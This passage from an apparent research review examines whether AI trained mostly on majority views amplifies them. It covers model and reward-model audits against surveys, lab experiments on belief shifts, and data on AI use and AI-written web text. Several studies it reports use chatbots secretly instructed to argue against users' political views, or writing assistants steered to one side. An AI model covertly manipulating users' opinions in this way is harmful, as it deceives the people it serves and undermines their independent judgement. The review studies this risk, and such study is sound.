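They used six models and three other sets of survey questions to compare how evenly the answers were spread, on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split). People's answers scored 0.75. The models' stated percentages scored 0.85, slightly too even, and their choices scored 0.32. On a question with two options, these scores would correspond to splits of 79 to 21 among people, 72 to 28 in the stated percentages and 94 to 6 in the choices.

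Without AI, the town would have 90.3% of the influence in the district. If the larger share in each split were the town's and reliance on the AI were equal, an AI that passes on a 94 to 6 split would amplify the town's influence, while one that passes on a 72 to 28 split would reduce it. The same model could do either, depending on whether a visitor asks for an answer or for the range of opinion.

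Part of the gap may come from the wording of the first prompt, which for countries asked for the answer of "a typical respondent". The typical answer is arguably the most common one, so a person who knew that 79% of townspeople call the road safe could reasonably say "safe" every time. The stated percentages were better at describing how divided people were, but no better overall at identifying a group's most common answer.

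To remedy this, the researchers average the two sets of probabilities, using a weight learned from data. The average matched the model's most likely choice 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. Averaging increased the distance from human opinion only from 28.8% to 33.8%. This gives researchers who simulate surveys a better description of the model, but it doesn't change the answers users get from the model.

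### Audits of reward models

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven open versions of the reward models used in preference tuning. Each model scored every option of a survey question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages. Survey audits usually summarise the match with a group as

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two sets of percentages) / (largest possible distance)

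averaged over the questions.

The seven models differed widely in how well they matched people overall, from 0.73 to 0.93 on one dataset. But on OpinionQA, the order of 60 American demographic groups by how well each model matched them was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the South with less formal education best, and people with strong political ideologies or certain religions worse. Elle found no evidence that instructing the models to favor a particular group could overcome these differences.

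A high match score does not necessarily mean that tuning will favor a group, because the model and the group may both simply spread their answers evenly over the options. Liu and colleagues found that Mongolia was the second-best match for one model's stated percentages among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers and the model's were both spread almost evenly.

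The same could happen with a reward model. Suppose its scores translate into 55% for "safe" and 45% for "dangerous". One group splits 50 to 50 and another 90 to 10 in favor of "safe". Alignment is 0.95 with the first group and 0.65 with the second. But if a developer uses those scores to tune an evenly split model with a weak penalty (λ = 0.1), the tuned model outputs "safe" 88% of the time, close to the second group's 90%. A reward model can therefore have a higher alignment score with one group while the model tuned on it ends up closer to another.

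### What multiple-choice questions cannot show

Survey questions force a model to choose one answer, while users' questions usually leave room for several views. If a model is asked whether the valley road is safe in November and can only say "yes" or "no", it might always say "yes". If it can answer freely, it might say that the road is usually safe but floods after two days of rain, which tells visitors what the farmers know. It could also write a long answer that never mentions the flooding. Its multiple-choice result would be the same in both cases.

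Answers can also change with the form of the question. Elle cites earlier research in which chatbots refused survey questions, gave invalid answers or contradicted themselves when the format changed. That was one reason to study reward models, which only have to score the options.

A model can match people's answers to each question separately and still misrepresent how those answers go together. Suppose 60% of a population want to raise the road and 60% want a swimming pool. The supporters could be largely the same people or mostly different ones, and a model could get both percentages right but the overlap wrong. Williams and colleagues tested this on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, using the small model phi-3. Training phi-3 on Reddit posts from particular groups brought it closer to people's answers on individual questions than simply telling it which group to imitate. Telling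 it which group to imitate was slightly better at reproducing how answers to different questions went together, but neither method reproduced this well.

An audit that counts every survey question equally is also a poor measure of how often people see skewed answers. A model could be balanced on abortion but badly skewed on the valley road, which is what the district's visitors ask about.

### Newer models

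Developers change their tuning methods from one model to the next, so results for GPT-4 may not apply to its successors. Liu and colleagues included one model from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table uses their scores for how evenly each model spread its choices when answering for a group. The last column converts each score into an equivalent split between two options.

| Source of answers | Evenness | Equivalent split |
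|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 79 to 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.50 | 89 to 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 90 to 10 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.39 | 92 to 8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 95 to 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.20 | 97 to 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 99 to 1 |

DeepSeek's model came closest to people, but it still concentrated its choices too much. Llama 3.1, from 2024, was almost as close, while GPT-4.1, from 2025, was the furthest, so newer models are not consistently better.

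## Experiments with people: whether using a skewed model shifts beliefs

Experiments show that an AI's answers can shift people's beliefs, but the size of the shift varies widely. People who judged faces alongside a skewed classifier moved most of the way to its answers within one session. A chatbot that covertly argued against its users' political views for eight weeks hardly changed those views, while a single open argument shifted many people's views. In most of these experiments the researchers chose the AI's position, so the results are better evidence about reliance (β) than about majorities.

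### A slight lean that grew

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) recreated much of the feedback loop in a laboratory task. Their experiments involved 1,401 people in all.

In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second each, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the trials, after which people partly corrected themselves.

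The researchers then trained an image classifier on those 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were again sadder. It labeled 65% of the new arrays "more sad."

Another 50 people first judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them "more sad". For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's and could then change theirs. Their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising from 50.7% in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50. That final figure is about three quarters of the way from their original 49.9% to the classifier's 65%. Copying can't explain the shift, because people gave these answers before seeing the classifier's.

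The researchers did not train a new classifier on these later answers, so the experiment covers only one cycle, from people to AI and back to people. It does not test whether a second cycle would increase the effect.

### Why the classifier exaggerated

Glickman and Sharot explained the rise from 53% to 65% by retraining the classifier on different labels for the same kind of arrays.

| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Labels saying "more sad" | Classifier's answers saying "more sad" |
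|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| Correct labels with a 3-point bias | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| People's answers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random labels with a 3-point bias | 50% | 53% | 100% |

When the labels were nearly all correct, the classifier could predict them from the faces, and calling happy arrays sad would almost always have been wrong. Random labels had no relation to the faces, so the classifier matched the most labels by always choosing the majority label. People's answers fall between these two cases, probably because people were close to guessing on the arrays that were hard to judge.

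This classifier always gives its most likely answer. A language model that samples from its probabilities would not turn 53% into 100% this way, though preference collapse can have a similar effect. In the district, a question that mentions heavy rain resembles the second row, because most passages about the road in the rain may come from farmers. A question that asks only whether the road is safe has no such clue, so a model that picks the most likely answer will give the town's answer.

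### People instead of a classifier

Glickman and Sharot also ran a version without AI. Fifty people studied 100 arrays with the first group's answers, then judged ten new arrays each. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the first group's rate. When 50 more people were shown these answers while judging arrays, their share of "more sad" answers went only from 50.6% to 51.5%, with no upward trend.

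In this comparison, the human answers were less skewed than the classifier's, and participants also knew that the answers came from a person. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers gave two more groups false information about the source of the answers.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Answers changed after a disagreement | Average rise in "more sad" answers |
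|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Person | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Person | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points, not significant |

How often people deferred depended mostly on whether the answers were labelled as human or AI. The drift in their own judgments depended on both the answers and the label, although the label's effect appeared only as a faster increase over time. Slightly biased human answers had no detectable effect when people knew they came from humans, but shifted judgments when people thought they came from an AI. An AI that only repeats a majority's views could therefore have more influence than the majority itself.

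### Moving dots and pictures of managers

In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots was going from left to right. They worked with three simple programs: one that was always accurate, one that was about 25 points too high on average, and one that made large random errors. After each estimate, but before seeing the program's answer, they said how much weight to give the program.

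The biased program raised people's own average error towards the right from 0.6 to 2.7 points. When a separate group of 50 used only that program for five blocks, their bias averaged 5 points and grew with practice. The accurate program cut the average size of people's errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People therefore learn from a skewed AI and an accurate one through the same process. If an AI gave the farmers' correct answer about the road, relying on it more would help the townspeople.

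Participants reported that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures the two had equal influence. People who don't notice a biased AI's influence on them have no reason to discount what it says.

The last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for photographs of a financial manager. White men are not a majority of the profession in the United States, where only 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, each with a different combination of race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, that share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

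### Why faces are weak evidence about politics

Participants saw each array of faces for only half a second, had no earlier opinion about it and did not discuss it with friends. Political beliefs come with reasons, loyalties and other sources of information, all of which could reduce the effect of an AI's answer. The experiments also did not establish how long the learned bias lasts.

The face task had no majority group either. The 53% was a slight tendency in people's answers, whereas the district's 80% are a group whose experience differs from that of the other 20%. No participant was in the position of a farmer who had seen the flood and knew why the AI was wrong.

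The classifier gives one of two answers without a reason, while a chatbot can present both sides, explain its answer and respond to objections. A skewed chatbot could therefore shift beliefs less than the classifier, because users can ask about the other view, or more, because explanations can persuade people who would ignore a bare answer.

### Advice that amplifies or reverses a stereotype

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested advice with and without explanations. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of young white men and women and picked character traits that fitted their first impressions. Earlier raters had scored how strongly people associate each trait with men or women. Working alone, participants chose more stereotypically male traits for men and more stereotypically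 female traits for women.

Participants then judged new faces with recommendations that they believed came from an AI analyzing the photographs. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose the recommended traits beforehand. In the other two, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote short descriptions around traits the researchers supplied. Recommendations that followed the stereotypes increased participants' bias in all four experiments, and recommendations that contradicted them reversed it. Neutral descriptions eliminated the bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth, in which GPT-3.5's wording was less restricted.

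Allan and colleagues measured the bias in participants' choices as a share of the bias in the advice. In the second experiment, this share was 0.46 for advice that followed stereotypes and 0.29 for advice that contradicted them. They conclude that advice that reinforces stereotypes spreads more easily. This would favor a majority whose views are already familiar.

But this measure includes the bias that people had before they received any advice. Suppose people give the advice a weight of β, and let b be their initial bias as a share of the bias in the advice. Then

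share with reinforcing advice = β + (1 − β)b

share with contradicting advice = β − (1 − β)b

If people relied equally on both kinds of advice, a reliance of 0.375 and an initial bias of 0.136 would produce shares of exactly 0.46 and 0.29. The difference between the shares therefore doesn't show that people relied more on advice they already agreed with. If reliance was the same for both kinds, it is the average of the two shares, which is 0.29, 0.38, 0.48 and 0.46 in the four experiments.

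GPT-3.5's explanatory descriptions in the third experiment were significantly more effective at countering stereotypes than the unexplained recommendations in the second, but no better at reinforcing them. Explanations may help a minority view more than a majority view because people need less convincing of what they already think.

The recommendations stayed on the screen while participants chose, so the results measure how far people followed advice they could see. The experiments did not test whether participants' bias had changed once the advice was gone.

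### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI can also influence people while they write, by suggesting how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong lean, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported its assigned side.

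People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

The assistant shifted people's posts by about 0.5 standard deviations but their survey answers by only about 0.2. Later training data could therefore shift towards an AI's view faster than the population's beliefs do. In the district, a farmer in a hurry might accept a sentence calling the road safe without believing it, and the next model would learn from that sentence. In the experiment, the shift was nearly twice as large in posts written in under 160 seconds as in those that took four to six minutes.

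Few people noticed that the assistant leaned to one side. Only 10% of those who agreed with it, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people, on more contentious topics including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. One of the researchers told Scientific American that telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they used it, did not protect them.

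### Indian writers and American suggestions

An assistant can favor one group without being instructed to. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave some of their 60 Indian and 58 American participants ordinary suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about their favorite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking a manager for leave. The first festival the assistant suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi.

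Indian and American essays were more alike when written with the assistant, with average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. When only the Indians used the assistant, their essays moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' unassisted writing, compared with a shift of 0.12 towards the Indians' unassisted writing when only the Americans used it. A simple program correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of essays written without the assistant and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, which named no foods or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

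Some essays written with the assistant also had less detail. Indians who wrote about Diwali without it described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those who used it tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The assisted essays were accurate, but a later model trained on them would learn less about Diwali.

The evidence that the assistant changed people's choices is weaker. Among the Indian participants, 3 of the 24 who wrote alone chose Christmas, as did 5 of the 36 who used the assistant, almost the same proportion. Indian celebrities appeared in 13 of the 24 essays written alone and 16 of the 36 written with the assistant, a difference that could easily be chance. The similarity tests also overstate the certainty of the results because they treat 2,784 pairs of unassisted essays as independent, when only 53 people wrote those essays.

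### Eight weeks of covert argument and one open conversation

Most experiments pay people to use a persuasive AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service that 3,160 registered voters from three American states used mostly for everyday tasks.

After at least four weeks, the researchers randomly chose some users for covert persuasion. Their chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other users had a chatbot without this instruction, and at the end of the eight weeks, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their view.

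| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect measured in standard deviations is only just significant in a one-sided test for change in the expected direction.

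The chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users assigned to covert persuasion never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create openings. But this explains only part of why covert persuasion had less effect than an open conversation. Among people the chatbot did argue with, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words in the sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

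Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, and they cancelled a follow-up survey that would have shown how much of it lasted. In an earlier test on the same service, users discussed social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions to favor it. Their attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations at first, but the shift shrank to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03 about nine weeks after the instructions ended.

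In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models openly trying to persuade were more effective than standard campaign advertisements.

A model that has learned a majority's views from its training data usually resembles the covert chatbot more than the open one, because its answers favor those views when a related subject comes up but it has no goal of changing anyone's mind. Suppose all 800 townspeople want the swimming pool and all 200 farmers want the road. If the model moved the farmers as much as the covert arguments moved voters, about 2 farmers would switch, and support for the pool would rise from 80% to 80.2%. If it moved them as much as an open conversation did, about 42 would switch, and support would rise to 84.2%.

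The covert experiment probably understates how much a skewed model shifts beliefs on questions of fact, because people ask those questions directly. A visitor who asks whether the valley road is safe gets the AI's skewed answer in full and may have no other source.

### What the results imply for reliance

In the theoretical model, reliance is a single number for each group, but the experiments suggest that it varies with the task, what people believe about the source, and whether they are looking for an answer. The table gives rough estimates of reliance. For the faces, the estimate is the share of disagreements in which people changed their answer. Most of the others are the distance people moved divided by their initial distance from the AI's position. The political estimates assume that a typical person started three points from the AI's position on the five-point scale.

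| Experiment | Implied reliance |
|---|---|
| Faces, answers labeled and produced by AI | 0.33 |
| Faces, answers labeled and produced by people | 0.11 |
| Moving dots, effect on people's own later estimates | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Pictures of financial managers | 0.11 |
| Character traits, with the advice on the screen | 0.29 to 0.48 |
| One open political conversation | 0.16 |
| Eight weeks of covert political argument | 0.02 |

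The district's usual reliance of 0.3 is therefore plausible when people have advice in front of them on a subject they know little about. It looks much too high for political views that the AI mentions only in passing. By the formula, an AI with 95% of its data from the town raises the town's weight in the final consensus by 2.4 points at a reliance of 0.3, 1.6 points at 0.16, and 0.3 points at 0.02.

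These comparisons are limited because reliance in the model is the AI's share of everything that changes a person's mind, and most of the experiments measured only the AI's influence. If eight weeks of talking to friends also changes political views very little, the AI's share could be well above 0.02. Only the face experiment measured both kinds of influence in the same way, and its participants deferred to an AI about three times as often as to another person. At those rates, someone who heard from one AI and ten people would give the AI a little over a fifth of the weight. But the people in that experiment were strangers, and friends may have more influence.

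### Whether minority users move more

If a model reproduces the majority's view, majority members mostly see what they already believe, while minority members have more room to shift toward that view. The evidence is mixed on whether minority members also give the AI more weight than majority members do.

In the writing experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, text from the assistant made up 53% of Indian participants' essays and 42% of American participants'. The Indians also edited suggestions in slightly more of their essays, so they used the assistant more even though it suited them less. Writing in a second language may explain this better than belonging to a group the model represents poorly.

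A gap of this size would have little effect in the theoretical model. An AI with representative data would give the town a weight of 0.841 if the townspeople had a reliance of 0.42 and the farmers 0.53, compared with 0.839 if both groups had a reliance of 0.42.

People can also resist an AI that disagrees with them. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, writers whose views probably differed from the assistant's accepted fewer of its suggestions. But the researchers had to infer those views from what people remembered afterwards, and the assistant may already have influenced their answers.

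The basic-income experiment allows a more direct comparison, because about 60% of the users assigned to covert persuasion had supported the policy beforehand and 33% had opposed it. The covert arguments moved the opponents, who were the minority, by 0.057 standard deviations and the supporters by 0.022. But the chatbot raised the subject more often when it was arguing for the policy, which may explain the difference. The open conversation moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, so being in the minority did not consistently make people easier to persuade.

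Election experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues suggest the opposite. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that conversations of about six minutes shifted Americans' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and that the chatbots were particularly effective with voters from the opposing side. Those voters started further from the chatbot's position, so their larger shift doesn't show that they gave the AI more weight.

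An AI could weaken a minority's influence without converting anyone. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they made anyone more confident. If that holds for a model that leans towards the town, talking to it would make the farmers less confident in their views without making the townspeople more confident in theirs.

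In the model of people who keep returning to their first opinion, lower confidence could mean lower stubbornness. Suppose everyone starts with a stubbornness of 0.3 and the AI reduces the farmers' stubbornness to 0.2. The town's weight in the district's average belief then rises from 0.855 to 0.892, even if nobody adopts an opinion from the AI, because the farmers listen more to the townspeople.

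## Deployed systems: who relies on AI and what flows back into the data

Outside the laboratory, researchers have measured who uses AI, how much online text it writes, and how people's messages to it change over time, but these findings do not show that a majority has gained influence. In the United States, richer and more educated people use AI more, while White Americans use it slightly less than other groups. About a quarter of web pages contain AI-written or AI-edited text. In chat logs, users' messages appear to have become slightly less varied after some model updates, for reasons that are unclear.

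### Who uses AI

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The table adds daily-use figures from the web edition of the same report (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Group | Use chatbots | Use them daily |
|---|---|---|
| White | 46% | 20% |
| Black | 49% | 24% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 26% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 70% | 47% |

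White Americans, the majority, use AI the least, but only Asian Americans differ greatly from the other groups. Republicans and Democrats use it at almost the same rate, 49% and 50%. Gaps this small hardly matter in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. If the townspeople's reliance on AI were 0.2 and the farmers' 0.25, the AI would start to amplify the town's influence at a training weight of 90.0% instead of 90.3%.

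Age and income make more difference. Chatbots are used by 66% of adults under 30 but 23% of those aged 65 or older, and by 66% of upper-income adults but 41% of lower-income ones. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company, cites a 2025 Brookings analysis in which 57% of adults, and 67% of those with a bachelor's degree, had used generative AI for personal purposes. GPT-3's quality filter favored text from wealthier and more educated areas, so the people whose writing is probably overrepresented also seem to use AI more, though they are a dominant group rather than a majority.

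Rich people's heavier use of AI doesn't necessarily increase their influence. Suppose the richest fifth of a population supplies half of the AI's data, and chatbot users have a reliance of 0.3. With the survey's usage rates for upper-income and lower-income adults, average reliance is about 0.20 among the rich and 0.12 among everyone else. If h is 5 and retention is 0.5, the rich have 10% of the influence without AI and 22% with it. If the usage rates were reversed, they would have 25%. Rich people already hear mostly from each other, so the AI spreads their views further when other people use it.

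Representation and use also overlap by language. English dominates the chatbot conversations sampled in *Whose Facts Count?* as well as the training data. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* counts more than 6,000 of the world's 7,000-plus living languages as digitally disadvantaged, meaning mainstream devices and software don't support them. Their speakers produce little training data and can barely use AI in their own language. If they use it in a more widely spoken language instead, they get answers learned mostly from other people's data.

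### Use and trust

Usage rates only roughly measure reliance, which also depends on how much people believe the answers. In the American survey, about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, but only 13% use them for news. The survey also found that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results. That is more than the share who use chatbots at all, so some people who don't use chatbots still see AI's answers.

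Three in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots help keep them informed, and 5% said chatbots do the opposite. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to lack confidence that American companies will develop AI responsibly (65% compared with 53%). Asian Americans are the most optimistic about AI's effect on their own lives. But a person can distrust an AI company and still believe its chatbot's answers. None of these questions measures how much weight people give those answers, which the theory depends on.

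### How much online text AI writes

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from the Common Crawl archive. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

Other estimates differ widely. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English websites from the Internet Archive. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the company Graphite's count of new English articles.

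| Source | What the researchers counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, first half of 2025 | 35% |
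| Axios | New English articles, early 2025 to early 2026 | About half, mostly AI-written |

New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. That doesn't explain why two studies of English pages in the same archive, a month apart, arrived at 10% and 33% using the same detector, Open Pangram.

Part of the difference comes from page length. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which were 42% of all captures. Even if none of those pages contained AI text, including them would lower the 33% figure only to about 19%.

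Much of the rest probably comes from correcting for the detector's errors. If f is the share of human pages that a detector wrongly flags and d is the share of AI pages that it catches, the simplest correction is

true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages, and f, the share of human-written pages it wrongly flags, is 1%. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports about that rate for pages from before ChatGPT. If the detector catches 90% of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is 10%. If it catches half, the share is 18%, and if it catches 30%, the share is 31%.

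Bestvater and colleagues compared the detector with a commercial version from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. But they would have agreed on about 90% by chance, because most pages contain no AI text. This figure is implied by the reported kappa of 0.61, which measures agreement beyond chance. Visokay and colleagues found the two versions' errors too closely related for one version to check the other independently. They instead estimated the error rates from texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, allowing the rates to differ by language and type of page. Their correction is weaker for other languages, because only one of their four test collections covered several languages.

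AI's share of training data depends on which websites a developer collects, so even an exact count of AI text on the web would not give it. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least central websites, those with the fewest important links to them, and on 11.6% of pages from the most central. It appeared on 29.5% of .com pages and about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. A developer who favors well-known sites therefore collects less AI text than one who takes everything.

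The counts also don't show whose views the text expresses. A detector would flag a page whose author used AI to correct it without changing its argument. If a visitor asks an AI about the valley road and then repeats its view in a post they write themselves, the detector would count the post as human. The counts therefore don't measure the share of independent human text, which is needed to apply Taori and Hashimoto's limit on growing bias.

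So far, AI text has not visibly increased the overrepresentation of English. AI text is about twice as common on English-only pages as on pages without English, yet the English-only share of the pages Visokay and colleagues considered fell from 39.0% in January 2019 to 35.9% in August 2026.

### Machine translation in small languages

The best-documented feedback problem concerns languages with few speakers. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia and deleted almost everything in it because he believed the edition could not survive otherwise. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, the magazine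 estimated that more than two thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained some machine translation.

Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of text for a language with little text online, so developers who want their models to learn the language collect Wikipedia's pages. The models then learn the translation errors in those pages, and people can use the models to write more pages.

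Other websites have the same problem. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) finds that machine translations make up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. The paper's limited investigation suggests that much of this text was translated from low-quality English pages, probably made to earn advertising revenue. *SMOL* (2025), which presents professional translations for 115 underrepresented languages, warns that better translation systems could put more AI text online and contaminate data collected later.

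Machine translation can also make a majority's training weight look smaller than it is. Suppose the farmers have their own dialect, and 200 of the district's 1,000 pages are in it. If half of those 200 are machine translations of town pages, the farmers wrote only 10% of the data, and the town's training weight is 90%. A count by language would give the farmers 20% and the town 80%.

Tests contaminated with AI-generated text could make the damage harder to notice. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced the human translations in a standard test with translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Most translation systems scored higher on the altered test, and their ranking could reverse.

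These cases show machine text filling a source that developers use, but they don't include a before-and-after comparison of a model trained on that source, so the size of the final effect is unknown. The errors are also mostly linguistic. A model could write poor Greenlandic without giving Danish or English speakers' opinions any more weight.

### A model of beliefs that lock in

Qiu and colleagues study whether the feedback loop can entrench a false belief. In their formal model, everyone keeps making new observations of the same unknown quantity, such as daily traffic on the valley road. Users talk only to the AI, which combines their beliefs and reports the result.

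Beliefs have an average and a level of confidence. With x for how much the AI trusts each user and y for how much each user trusts the AI, confidence develops as follows:

user's confidence = own evidence + y × (AI's last confidence)

AI's confidence = own evidence + x × (sum of users' last confidence)

The AI's answer contains users' own earlier beliefs, so users who rely on it count those beliefs twice. When n users pass confidence to the AI and get it back, that confidence is multiplied by nxy.

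If nxy is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and new observations eventually bring everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new evidence arrives only one observation at a time. The earliest observations then dominate, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching the truth is zero. In their numerical runs, beliefs converged on the truth when nxy was 0.9 and on a false value every time when it was 1.1.

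With 100 users, the condition for lock-in holds if x and y are both above 0.1. In a district of 1,000, they only have to exceed about 0.032. The threshold would be far lower for an AI with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. If the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, x would be 1/n, and lock-in would require y above 1, meaning users would have to trust the AI more than their own observations.

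The model doesn't divide users into a majority and a minority. Because the AI trusts all users equally, 800 townspeople and 200 farmers would influence the locked-in belief in proportion to their numbers. The whole district could become confident in a false figure without the town gaining more influence than its share of the population.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano play both 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit and an authority that summarised all their opinions. The simulated people then updated their opinions. On all four topics, including population decline and money in American politics, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

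Opinions started in two camps on whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring, with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, they had gathered around 0.9. Simple averaging would have kept them near 0.5, so the language model's leanings or its way of summarising probably contributed. Opinions were nearly balanced at the start, so the result doesn't show a large majority growing larger.

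### Chat logs before and after model updates

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a free website. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. They then used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged 5.4 million of these in a tree, with broad themes near the root and specific concepts at the ends of the branches.

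Their main measure takes two random concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. The messages are diverse if most pairs meet only at the root rather than in a small branch. The main analysis used only value-laden concepts, which concern morality, politics or religion.

The researchers checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the website switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, they found statistically significant declines at all three switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. Results on other measures were mostly similar, although one measure rose after the second GPT-3.5 switch.

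They then followed the most active 1% of users and estimated how each person's diversity changed with each update. The table shows their estimates converted to standard deviations of the variation left after controlling for time, language and other factors.

| Measure of diversity | Change per update | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure, value-laden concepts | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Evenness across topics, value-laden concepts | −0.11 | 0.035 |
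| Difference between conversations, value-laden concepts | −0.11 | 0.030 |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden concepts | −0.001 | 0.98 |
| Main measure, all concepts, automated messages removed | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Main measure, all concepts and messages | −0.03 | 0.50 |

All six estimates are negative, but the largest are only about a ninth of a standard deviation. Two are statistically significant individually, but neither would be after a standard correction for six tests. The analysis of value-laden concepts includes 181 to 272 people, depending on the measure.

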